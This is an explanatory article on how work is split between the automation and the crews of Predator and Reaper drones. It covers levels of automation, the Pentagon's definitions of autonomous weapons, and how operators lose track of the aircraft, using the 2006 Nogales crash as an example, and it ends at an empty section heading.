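# Predator and Reaper drones: the division of work between machine and operator, and the limits of operator oversight

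## The aircraft, the crew and the people who watch the video

The MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper are American military aircraft, built by the Californian manufacturer General Atomics, that fly with no one on board. They carry cameras and missiles and can stay in the air for many hours. A crew controls them from consoles on the ground, usually by satellite and often from another continent, while people at other bases watch the video and report what they think it shows. The aircraft handles parts of the flight by itself, and software now does some of the searching, but humans still decide what the people in the video are doing and what to do about them.

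The arrangement relies on oversight, meaning a person's ability to notice a system's mistakes and correct them in time. How well the crews and analysts can do this depends a good deal on where each person sits, which screens each can see, and how long a message takes to arrive.

The word "drone" draws attention to the aircraft and away from the people and equipment that support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022) describes an unmanned aircraft system as an aircraft paired with a ground control station, the room or shelter that holds the crew's consoles. Elish's *24/7* (2018), an ethnography of Air Force drone operations, examines the wider "drone operation", which includes the analysts, mechanics, lawyers, satellites and undersea cables without which the aircraft would be useless.

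### From the Predator to the Reaper

The Predator first flew in 1994, and in 1995 American forces sent it to watch the war in Bosnia. It was slow, propeller-driven and unarmed. Its appeal was that it could circle over one place for most of a day. According to Taranto's *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (2013), the Secretary of Defense chose the Air Force to operate it in April 1996. At the time it was called the RQ-1, with R for reconnaissance and Q for unmanned aircraft.

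In 2001 engineers armed the Predator with the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile. The first known killing by a drone came later that year, after the attacks of 11 September. The Air Force changed the aircraft's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1 in 2002, with the M standing for "multi-role", and retired it in 2018.

The Reaper is larger and more powerful than the Predator, and flies higher, faster and farther. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*, gives it a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres) and a range of 1,400 nautical miles (about 2,600 kilometres). According to Taranto, the Predator's primary job was to collect intelligence, with strikes second, whereas the Reaper's primary job is to strike. Crews flew both aircraft from the same ground control station, so their workplace changed much less than the aircraft did.

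Taranto writes that the Predator can fire its missiles "autonomously". He probably means that it can attack without help from a second aircraft, because it carries the camera that finds the target, the laser that marks it and the missile. He does not mean that the Predator picks its own targets. In the ground control stations that Elish visited, the pilot controlled the weapons and the sensor operator controlled the laser.

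The US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have both flown these aircraft. The Air Force generally works with troops on the ground, while the CIA has run a covert programme in countries where the United States was not officially at war. The government did not acknowledge that programme until 2013. Nearly all the evidence about crews and their errors comes from the Air Force.

### One mission, from take-off to report

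The Air Force calls its method remote split operations because two crews in different places share each flight. A launch crew works at an airfield within reach of the area to be watched. It controls the aircraft by direct radio, which works only while nothing, including the curve of the earth, blocks the path between the antennas. The launch crew handles the takeoff, manually or with automation on newer equipment, and climbs the aircraft to a safe height.

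The launch crew then hands the aircraft over to a mission crew in the United States, at a base such as Creech in Nevada, which connects to it by satellite. Once the two crews have checked that the mission crew's station has control, the launch crew gives up control and can prepare another aircraft. The mission crew flies the aircraft to the assigned area and circles there. When its shift ends, another crew takes over while the aircraft stays in the area. At the end of the flight, the mission crew brings the aircraft back towards the airfield, and the launch crew takes control again and lands it.

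A crew stays near the runway mostly because of the delay in the satellite link. A geostationary communications satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A command travels some 72,000 kilometres up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video showing its effect travels the same distance back. At the speed of light, those 144,000 kilometres take 0.48 seconds, which is unavoidable with a satellite at that height. Compressing, encrypting and relaying the video add to the delay, and crews commonly speak of one to two seconds in all. This is tolerable in level flight, but less so close to a runway, where a pilot relying on the screen is correcting for a position the aircraft has already left. The delay also affects camera work. A car moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in two seconds, so a sensor operator who follows it by hand has to steer ahead of the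 picture.

One aircraft cannot watch a place indefinitely, because it has to refuel. The Air Force keeps a surveillance position filled around the clock by sending the next aircraft before the last one leaves. Each such position is called a combat line, or orbit. Elish, using figures from a 2014 study by Kreuzer, writes that one 24-hour operation needs four aircraft and 210 people, 61 of them deployed near the area of flight and 149 in the United States. These figures support her description of drones as "far from 'unmanned'".

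### Who does what, and who can see it

The crew has three members. The pilot flies the aircraft and controls its weapons. The sensor operator, in the next seat, steers the cameras and the targeting laser. The mission intelligence coordinator connects them with intelligence staff elsewhere.

Elish describes the ground control station as dark, cold and full of equipment that looks several generations old. The pilot and sensor operator share at least six screens, which show the camera picture, maps, the aircraft's speed and altitude, other intelligence, and several windows of typed chat. One pilot told her it looked as if someone had kept adding screens because each seemed a good idea. A former fighter pilot said the F-22 felt like "a second skin" and called the drone station the "worst designed system in history". These are two opinions, both from people who had to use the station.

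Most of the first drone pilots had flown F-15 or F-16 fighters. As demand grew, the Air Force took pilots straight from flight school, and then set up a separate career for drone pilots with about a year of training, including 36 simulator missions. It still had too few trained pilots, so in 2015 it cut the number of flights it had planned.

The crew and everyone else watching see the ground through full-motion video, the continuous stream from the aircraft's camera. Unlike a photograph, the video shows movement, but it covers only a narrow area. A lens set to a one-degree field of view covers a strip about 105 metres wide on ground six kilometres away. At ten degrees the strip is about a kilometre wide, but a person on the screen is only a tenth as tall. The sensor operator can therefore view one courtyard closely or a village in less detail, and everyone else watching the stream sees only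 the area where the sensor operator has pointed the camera.

The work of turning that stream into something a commander can use is called processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. Processing makes the raw signal viewable and files it with its time and place. In exploitation, an analyst interprets the video, judging for example that a shape is a truck, that the truck has stopped and that four people got out. Dissemination sends the result to those who need it. Some analysts go back over recordings and write longer reports. Others, called screeners, watch live and tell a particular crew what they see. Elish places such analysts in Florida and Virginia, among other states. Their number matters because the cameras produce far more video than people can watch.

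The drone often supports a unit of soldiers. An air controller (formally, a joint terminal attack controller), who is with the unit or at a command post nearby, speaks to the drone's crew on the unit's behalf. The ground commander decides what the unit needs and whether to ask for an attack. Before authorising an attack, officers at command posts are supposed to weigh the information from the drone against other sources and work through a long series of checklists. Military lawyers assess the likely harm to civilians.

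These people are rarely in the same room, so they depend on a few limited channels. The pilot talks to the air controller by radio, through a satellite link to the aircraft, which transmits the pilot's voice to the ground. Screeners mostly type into secure chat rooms, where the mission intelligence coordinator reads their messages and passes on what seems to matter. Secure telephone lines connect the crew with other staff. A spoken message gets attention at once, whereas a typed one competes with every other open window but can be reread. A screener's doubt may pass through the coordinator, the pilot and the air controller before it reaches the commander, and each of them can shorten it.

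The video does not always reach the person who decides, because only some ground units carry a receiver that displays it. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* described a case from February 2010 in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. A Predator crew in Nevada was following three vehicles. The commander on the ground, seven miles away, could not see them and relied on the crew's account that they carried insurgents. The vehicles carried civilians, and up to 23 died when a helicopter attacked. The commander had formal authority to stop the attack but no view of his own to check the crew's account against.

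### The fleet in 2026

The Air Force was short of crews in 2015, but by 2026 it was short of aircraft. In May, Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators that the fleet had fallen to about 135 Reapers and was still filling 56 combat lines worldwide, Defense News reported. That is about 2.4 aircraft per line, compared with four in Elish's older figure. Different basing, longer flights or heavier use of each aircraft could explain the difference, but in any case the fleet has few aircraft to spare. At the hearing, Senator Kevin Cramer reminded Tabor of a long-standing minimum of 189 aircraft.

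Most of the decline in the Reaper fleet came before the war with Iran. The Air Force had 351 Reapers in 2022, according to Geo News' *Congressional report* (2026), and 182 in October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. The Washington Times (2026) counted only 17 drones shot down by Yemen's Houthi rebels over nine years, so retirement, which was Air Force policy, must account for most of the drop.

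Just before the war began on 28 February 2026, the military had about 185 Reapers, 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps, not counting any flown by intelligence agencies (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites press reports, quoting three officials, that the military had lost at least 45 Reapers in operations against Iran by mid-August. The count was 28 in the spring. Subtracting those from the Air Force's 165 gives 137, close to Tabor's 135. Subtracting the 17 later losses from 135 leaves fewer than 120 Air Force Reapers by mid-August, unless the service had found replacements. This is an estimate from published counts, and the Congressional Research Service warns that its list may change.

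The same list includes three "MQ-1" aircraft that Iran shot down in 2026, eight years after the Air Force retired the Predator. They were probably Gray Eagles, a related Army drone designated MQ-1C.

Defense News noted that General Atomics built the Reaper for the uncontested skies of the counterterrorism wars after 2001. The Houthis still shot some down, and many more have been lost in the war with Iran. The Reaper is a slow target for real air defences, and it costs up to $50 million with a full set of sensors. Lost Reapers are difficult to replace because General Atomics has closed the production line and would need two to three years to restart it, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*. The company has fewer than ten to offer from stock and spare parts. The Senate Armed Services Committee nonetheless voted in June to limit retirements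 and enlarge the fleet by 2028.

In the longer term, the Air Force wants an aircraft cheap enough to lose. In April it asked industry for ideas for one that could spend at least four hours over a target area 200 kilometres away, and more than 50 companies answered. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has since joined the project, called Massed Modular Aircraft. In its solicitation, quoted in Defense Daily's *DIU And Air Force Collaborating On MQ-9A Follow-On*, the unit calls reliance on small numbers of aircraft costing over $30 million "unsustainable" against cheap anti-aircraft weapons.

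Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost* that the target price for the new aircraft is $10 million each. Comparing this with the Reaper's $50 million overstates the saving, because the lower figure excludes weapons and sensors, and the sensors make the Reaper expensive.

The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028* reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants operational prototypes in 2028, large-scale production from 2029 and 500 aircraft by 2032, if Congress pays for them. Meink called the project "the autonomous bomber", but the article also describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous aircraft can carry out some tasks without continuous human control, while people keep the others.

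## Which tasks the machine does and which the operator does

Neither "autonomous" nor "semi-autonomous" has a settled meaning, which is why Meink could call the planned aircraft an "autonomous bomber" while others called it semi-autonomous. Engineers use both words to describe how an aircraft flies, and the Pentagon's weapons policy uses them to describe how a weapon's target is chosen. A Reaper can be highly autonomous in flight but hardly at all in choosing targets, so it helps to consider each of its tasks separately.

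### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person could do, within rules set beforehand. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at 6,000 metres is automation, and so is a motor that keeps a camera steady.

Autonomy usually means more than automation, in that the machine has some freedom to choose how it reaches a goal. The border between the two is vague. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) as a capability that makes an action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing", so even simple automation counts. A narrower definition is more useful here. A Reaper that loses its satellite link and flies a route its pilot stored earlier is using automation. If it worked out a new route around a thunderstorm nobody had foreseen,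 it would be showing some autonomy.

The operator's role is called supervisory control, which means setting a goal, monitoring the result and stepping in when needed. The machine reaches the goal by running its own control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. To hold an altitude, for example, the autopilot reads the current altitude, compares it with the figure the pilot entered, moves the control surfaces and reads the altitude again.

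The satellite delay makes an onboard autopilot useful. If a pilot in Nevada steers by hand and waits two seconds to see the effect of each correction, the pilot can make at most 30 corrections a minute. McCarley and Wickens describe this habit of moving the controls and then waiting in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, a review of research from about 2005. The autopilot does not have to wait for the satellite, so the pilot can leave the fast corrections to it and send only occasional instructions, for which a two-second delay hardly matters.

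### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation came from work on undersea robots, which also suffer from slow communication. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In simplified wording, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
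2. The computer lists the available options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only when its program calls for it.
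10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight. If the operator does nothing, whether distracted or unsure, the machine at level 6 goes ahead instead of waiting as it would at level 5.

The scale deals mainly with choosing and acting, though, and much of the work around a Reaper consists of looking at video and working out what it shows. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Sheridan and two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, therefore divided a task into four functions and rated each one separately, from low automation to high:

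- **Gathering information** covers sensing and recording. At a low level a machine moves a sensor to scan a scene, and at a high level it filters out what it classes as unimportant.
- **Analysing information** covers drawing conclusions from the data, such as predicting where a vehicle will be in a minute.
- **Deciding** covers choosing among possible actions, and here the ten levels apply most directly.
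- **Acting** covers carrying out the choice.

In their design advice, the three researchers accepted high automation of information gathering and analysis where the machine is reliable. For decisions that could do great harm, they wanted automation low enough to keep the person involved in the choice.

### The Reaper, task by task

The table applies Parasuraman and his colleagues' four functions to the Reaper, based on what the aircraft and its crew ordinarily do. Parasuraman and his colleagues did not rate the Reaper themselves.

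| Task | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course and height | Machine reads its instruments | Machine compares the readings with the set values | Pilot chooses the values | Machine moves the control surfaces |
| Navigating | Machine finds its position | Machine calculates how far it is off the route | Pilot chooses the route | Machine flies the route |
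| Following the lost-link plan | Machine detects the loss of signal | Machine checks its position against the plan | Pilot stores the plan beforehand; machine starts it | Machine flies the plan |
| Landing by hand | Camera and instruments supply the view | Pilot judges height and drift | Pilot | Pilot uses stick, pedals and throttle |
| Landing automatically | Machine | Machine | Pilot orders the landing and can call it off | Machine |
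| Pointing the camera | Camera records where it points | Sensor operator | Sensor operator | Sensor operator steers; machine steadies the picture |
| Tracking a vehicle | Camera records the vehicle | Machine finds the best match in each new frame | Sensor operator picks the vehicle | Machine turns the camera |
| Recognising what is seen | Camera records; sensor operator chooses where to look | Crew and analysts, sometimes with software that marks objects | Crew and analysts settle on a description | Crew and analysts report it |
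| Releasing a weapon | Camera and laser supply picture and distance | Crew and analysts | Commander authorises; pilot decides to fire | Pilot fires; missile steers towards the laser spot |

The machine does most of the work in the upper rows, where the task is to keep a measurable quantity, such as height, position or distance from a route, close to a set value. Instruments can measure any error in these quantities. Recognition has been automated later and less completely, because no instrument on a Reaper can measure whether a man in a courtyard is a fighter or a farmer.

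One aircraft can therefore operate at several levels of automation at once, so an average level would not describe any of its tasks. When a Reaper circles a village, its altitude control may be at about level 7, because the aircraft makes each correction and then displays the result. Its camera may be near level 1 because the sensor operator is steering it by hand. Weapon release also stays near the bottom of the scale, even though the missile does much of its own steering after launch.

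The level of automation also changes during a flight. When the sensor operator switches on the tracker, the machine starts steering the camera. If the link fails, flight control immediately moves to the highest level of automation. Crews have to keep track of which tasks they are controlling, and mistakes about this have contributed to accidents.

The table also applies to the Predator with few changes, since crews flew both aircraft from the same station. Taranto examined 88 accidents involving human error between 2006 and 2011 and found no statistically significant difference between the two aircraft in the kinds of error. He concluded that requirements for human performance should be based on the ground control station rather than the type of aircraft. A sample of 88 accidents could miss a modest difference, but the result gives no reason to treat flying the Reaper as a new kind of job.

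### Stick and pedals, or waypoints

The Predator's pilot has a stick, pedals and a view from a camera in the nose, much as in a cockpit. Global Hawk, a larger, unarmed American surveillance aircraft of the same period, has no such controls. Its operators prepare a route as a series of waypoints, which are stored positions with instructions attached, and then monitor the flight with a keyboard and mouse. The aircraft takes off and lands by itself. A Predator pilot can also use an autopilot and stored waypoints, so the difference is mainly in how the two aircraft are normally flown.

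According to McCarley and Wickens, continuous manual control probably puts the heaviest mental load on the operator, and communication delays add to it. Full automation removes that load but can leave the operator slow to intervene and less aware of the aircraft's condition. In their example, when ice forms on the wings, a pilot steering by hand might notice the aircraft handling differently, while an autopilot can keep compensating for the change without anyone noticing. Automation also moves work into flight planning, which sometimes took many weeks for a fully automated aircraft.

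An earlier group of researchers recommended a mixture of manual and automatic control for military drones. McCarley and Wickens doubted that one approach would suit every flight. They suggested that full automation may be appropriate for an aircraft that spends many hours over one place. Much of a Reaper's flying fits that description, which is a good argument for letting the autopilot fly while the crew watches the video.

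In take-off and landing, the pilot's position matters as well as the amount of automation. The Hunter and the Pioneer, two older American drones, had a pilot standing outside near the runway with a joystick like a model aircraft's. When the drone flew towards the pilot, pushing the joystick right sent it to the pilot's left. Take-off and landing errors made up 67 per cent of the Hunter's accidents involving human factors and 78 per cent of the Pioneer's. The shares for the Predator and Global Hawk were lower, although a human pilot still landed the Predator. These figures do not measure how often each drone crashed, but they are consistent with the awkward design of the Hunter's and Pioneer's controls.

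### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of military drones often use simpler terms than the ten levels. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot take a given step until the person acts. A human is on the loop when the machine goes ahead while the person watches and can stop it. The boundary between the two lies between levels 5 and 6. A human is out of the loop when the person cannot intervene in time to matter. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for a person who has lost track of what the machine is doing, which can happen even to someone with full authority to stop it.

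These terms, like the levels, apply to individual tasks. The Reaper's pilot is in the loop for firing a missile, on the loop for an automatic landing, and out of the loop for navigation after the link fails. Saying that a drone "has a human in the loop" therefore conveys little without naming the task.

Policy can also reserve for the operator a decision that the machine could make itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, because it can carry out a whole attack while a person supervises. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final choice to attack or abort, which puts the person in the loop. A change in operating rules could limit the operator to supervising without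 any change to the aircraft.

The Pentagon has been inconsistent about these terms. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that the department's directive on autonomous weapons maintains that an operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Before the directive was revised in 2023, the think tank CSIS had pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise reads the directive as requiring human judgment over the use of force, which a person can exercise by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. The official may have described current practice correctly, but the directive does not guarantee that an operator will stay in the loop.

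The military's targeting doctrine now allows for a change in this division of work. Bloomberg News reviewed a revision approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision says that in present systems "a human initiates actions", and it envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

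### Two meanings of "semi-autonomous"

The Predator and the Reaper are semi-autonomous in the everyday sense because they do some tasks without continuous human control, as an airliner on autopilot does.

The Pentagon defines autonomy in weapons by whether the system or an operator selects the target. The definition appears in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose current published version took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive applies to armed platforms that people operate remotely, so it covers the Reaper. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can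 override, if the weapons can select and attack targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch to a target that a person has identified. The primer treats "semi-autonomous" and "human in the loop" as equivalent, but with these missiles a person is in the loop for the choice of target and not for the flight.

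These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revision appears to have become public by early October. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest available, though an unpublished revision could exist.

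An automatic tracker is semi-autonomous in the everyday sense, but it does not make the Reaper an autonomous weapon. The sensor operator marks a car on the screen, and the software stores the pattern of light and dark in its image. In each new frame, the software searches for the closest match and turns the camera to keep that match in the centre, so the operator no longer has to steer continuously. The Reaper is still not an autonomous weapon because a person chose the car and a person must decide to attack it.

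If the car passes under a bridge beside a similar one, the tracker could follow the wrong car out. The laser points where the camera points, so a missile guided by it would hit a car that nobody had selected. The Reaper would still count as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition is based on what a system is meant to do, and this would be a malfunction. Preventing the mistake depends on the sensor operator noticing the switch. McCarley and Wickens cite experiments in which automation that was more than 80 per cent reliable still helped operators with both the automated task and other work, although they call the threshold approximate. A tracker could meet that standard and save the sensor operator a lot of effort, yet be far too unreliable to aim a laser without supervision.

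An aircraft circling after its link has failed gives nearly the opposite result. In flight it reaches level 10, but only because no one can steer it, query it or call it back. Its software is no more capable than before and is following a plan that its pilot stored. As a weapon it has no autonomy, because it cannot choose a target and nobody can send the command to fire. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the earlier version of the directive, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed so that a loss of communications would not lead them to attack targets that no authorised operator had already selected.

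That rule does not prevent an attack from continuing after the link fails if an operator chose the target first. Just Security describes such a case in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, when small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their paths, pick out targets with onboard cameras and detonate after losing the signal. A Reaper that loses its link flies a waiting pattern instead.

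The phrase "specific target group" is the least certain part of the definition. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. A Reaper crew following one car with a live camera rarely faces this problem, because the crew can look again before firing. The problem becomes more serious as the time between selection and attack grows.

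The definition also covers only the end of the process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from detection to attack should now be treated as a weapon system. If a crew's software marks three vehicles out of 300 and the operator selects one of the three, the weapon is still semi-autonomous under the directive because a person made the selection, but the software has already excluded the other 297. Under the four-function model, this case would be classed as high automation of analysis and low automation of decision, which better shows a commander where a mistake could enter.

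### Levels of automation and teamwork

In a 2012 report, the Defense Science Board said the Pentagon should stop using levels of autonomy. It considered the many official studies of these levels unhelpful to designers and even counterproductive. It thought the studies focused on the computer, although the result depends on how computer and operator work together, and wrongly suggested that a vehicle could operate at one fixed level for an entire mission. The Board proposed that designers instead consider how to divide the work at each stage of a mission and at each rank of command, from the crew to the senior commander.

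The psychologist Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, argued in reply in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that designers have to decide how much of each task to automate, and that research shows the choice affects how well people perform. The best support for her position is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when machines moved from helping with analysis to choosing actions.

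The Reaper's table shows that the Board was right to object to single ratings for whole vehicles. The objection is much weaker against ratings of separate functions, and the Board's own proposal also requires designers to assign work to people or machines stage by stage. But the Board is still right that a table of who does what leaves out how the operator and the machine each get information about what the other is doing.

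In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues started from an understanding between the parties that they will work towards a shared goal and warn each other if they can no longer do so. To keep to it, each party must be able to predict what the other will do (mutual predictability) and redirect the other as conditions change (directability). The parties also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions that they repair when these diverge.

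A Reaper and its crew meet these conditions in one direction at best. The crew can usually predict what the autopilot will do if they remember its mode and the stored plan, but the autopilot cannot predict what the crew will do. The crew can redirect the aircraft whenever the link works, while the aircraft can influence the crew only through displays and alarms. They fall furthest short on common ground, because the flight computer stores a position and a route but not why the crew is watching a house. It therefore cannot warn them that a turn they have ordered will put a wall between the camera and the door.

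*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee that Endsley chaired, describes a team more loosely. People and AI systems count as a team when they must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, even if they are not equals. The committee wanted people to remain in charge, and it was concerned with systems that can share an understanding of the situation and adapt to their human partners. If the description were stretched to include a Reaper because neither aircraft nor crew can do the job alone, it would also include a driver and a car.

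The crew and aircraft are better described as a human team using a machine under supervisory control. The pilot, sensor operator, coordinator and screeners can question one another, explain their reasons and admit that they are unsure. The aircraft can do very little of this. A tracker that reported a doubtful match after the bridge and prompted the sensor operator to confirm the car would come closer to Klein's standard, because it would help to repair the common ground when it was lost. Without such help, the crew has to notice for itself when its idea of what the aircraft is doing is no longer correct.

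## How operators lose track of what the aircraft is doing

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) gives the usual definition, which divides it into perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a pilot might perceive that the altitude reading is falling, understand that the engine has stopped, and anticipate that the aircraft will soon sink behind a mountain and out of radio contact. In 2006, the pilot of a drone flying over Arizona saw that it was losing altitude but did not understand why.

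Mode confusion is a common reason operators lose track of what the aircraft is doing. A mode is a setting that changes what a control does, as caps lock changes what a keyboard types. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, describes mode confusion as a person overlooking the state of a system, which then behaves differently from what the person expects. For example, someone who doesn't notice that caps lock is on can press the right keys for a password and still enter it incorrectly.

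### What the crew cannot hear or feel

A pilot on board can tell that an engine has stopped without looking at an instrument, because the noise and vibration change, and can notice the horizon tilting in peripheral vision. An operator in a ground control station feels no motion, hears the computers instead of the engine, and sees outside the aircraft only through a narrow, delayed camera picture. Nearly all the information is visual, so somebody has to be looking at the right screen to notice a problem.

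A frozen screen is especially hard to notice. On a quiet night in level flight, most readings barely change, so a display that has stopped updating can look like steady flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the problem in *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the operator of the Arizona aircraft. When a console locked up, it displayed no fault message, and the pilot might notice only that some numbers were changing less often than usual.

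The controls are another difficulty. In a crewed aircraft, the left and right seats have controls that do the same things. The drone's two consoles also look alike, but *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* (Concannon and Worrells) points out that their controls do different things depending on whether a console is set up for the pilot or the sensor operator. This lets a crew move the flying to the second console if the first one breaks, but it also means that the same lever has two functions.

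### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, leaving the operator to do the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

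Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. Someone who has been watching a machine run the process, rather than running it by hand, has had little practice and may need several minutes to work out what is going on, which may be too long in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may require the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. She also observed that designers make mistakes that operators then have to cope with.

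If she was right, drone crews should manage routine flights well and rare emergencies badly, and the design of the console should cause some of their errors. The Arizona crash is a useful test because the ground control station recorded it to the second.

### The crash near Nogales

At about 3:50 in the morning on 25 April 2006, a Predator B (the manufacturer's name for the Reaper) hit a hillside about 10 nautical miles (19 kilometres) northwest of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. No one was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border, while General Atomics maintained it and supplied the pilots. The NTSB (2007) said this was its first investigation of an accident involving an unmanned aircraft.

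The pilot normally flew from the left console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the right one. Each console had a handle called the condition lever, with these functions:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
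| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

The trouble began before take-off, when the left console could not connect to the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). On the manufacturer's advice, a technician swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles. Both consoles then worked, and the flight left nearly two hours late. The NTSB later objected that such a swap may simply move an unsolved fault to the backup console.

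The pilot who took over at 3:00 had 519 hours on the original Predator, which has no condition lever to match between consoles, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had missed five training events, including the handover of an aircraft in flight, and there was no Predator B simulator to practice on. A trainee official had verbally approved him on condition that an instructor was in the ground control station whenever he flew, but that night the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.

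Some time after 3:00 the left console's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen readings. The pilot told the agent he needed the right console, and the agent left the room. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and the levers on the right console to match those on the left. The pilot later said he had been in a hurry and had not used the checklist. At some point he also called his instructor on a mobile phone.

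He switched control at 03:32:57. The right-hand lever was still in the middle position, where it had been locking the camera's iris, and it now shut off the fuel. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on a lower display, among other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by importance. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link. The upper display could have shown the engine readings in red, but the right console's screen did not include them because camera operators do not use them.

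The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He thought the right console had locked up as well. The NTSB found that it was working, and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. He decided to have the ground transmitter switched off so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link plan. He expected it to climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) and fly a set course until somebody restored contact. By 03:35:03, just over two minutes after the switch, the station had lost all data.

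The aircraft began to fly the plan, but without engine power it could only glide down. To save its battery, it shut off some equipment, including the backup satellite link and the transponder, which sends an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. It then sank out of reach of the ground antennas. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the controls were in the wrong positions and told the pilot. By then nobody could send the aircraft a correction, and the pilot did not know where it was when a controller asked.

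He was also mistaken about the plan. The pilot who prepared the flight had stored an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, well below the airspace reserved for the drone, so the drone might not have flown where he expected even if its engine had been running.

Bainbridge's argument fits this crash, except that the pilot had not lost his skills through hours of watching an autopilot. He had never practised this emergency on this aircraft. The designers' part in the error fits her argument better, since they gave one lever two functions and left the pilot to avoid confusing them. The lost-link plan also made recovery harder, because it gave him something to do without finding out what was wrong and cut the connection he needed to restart the engine.

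### Two explanations of the crash

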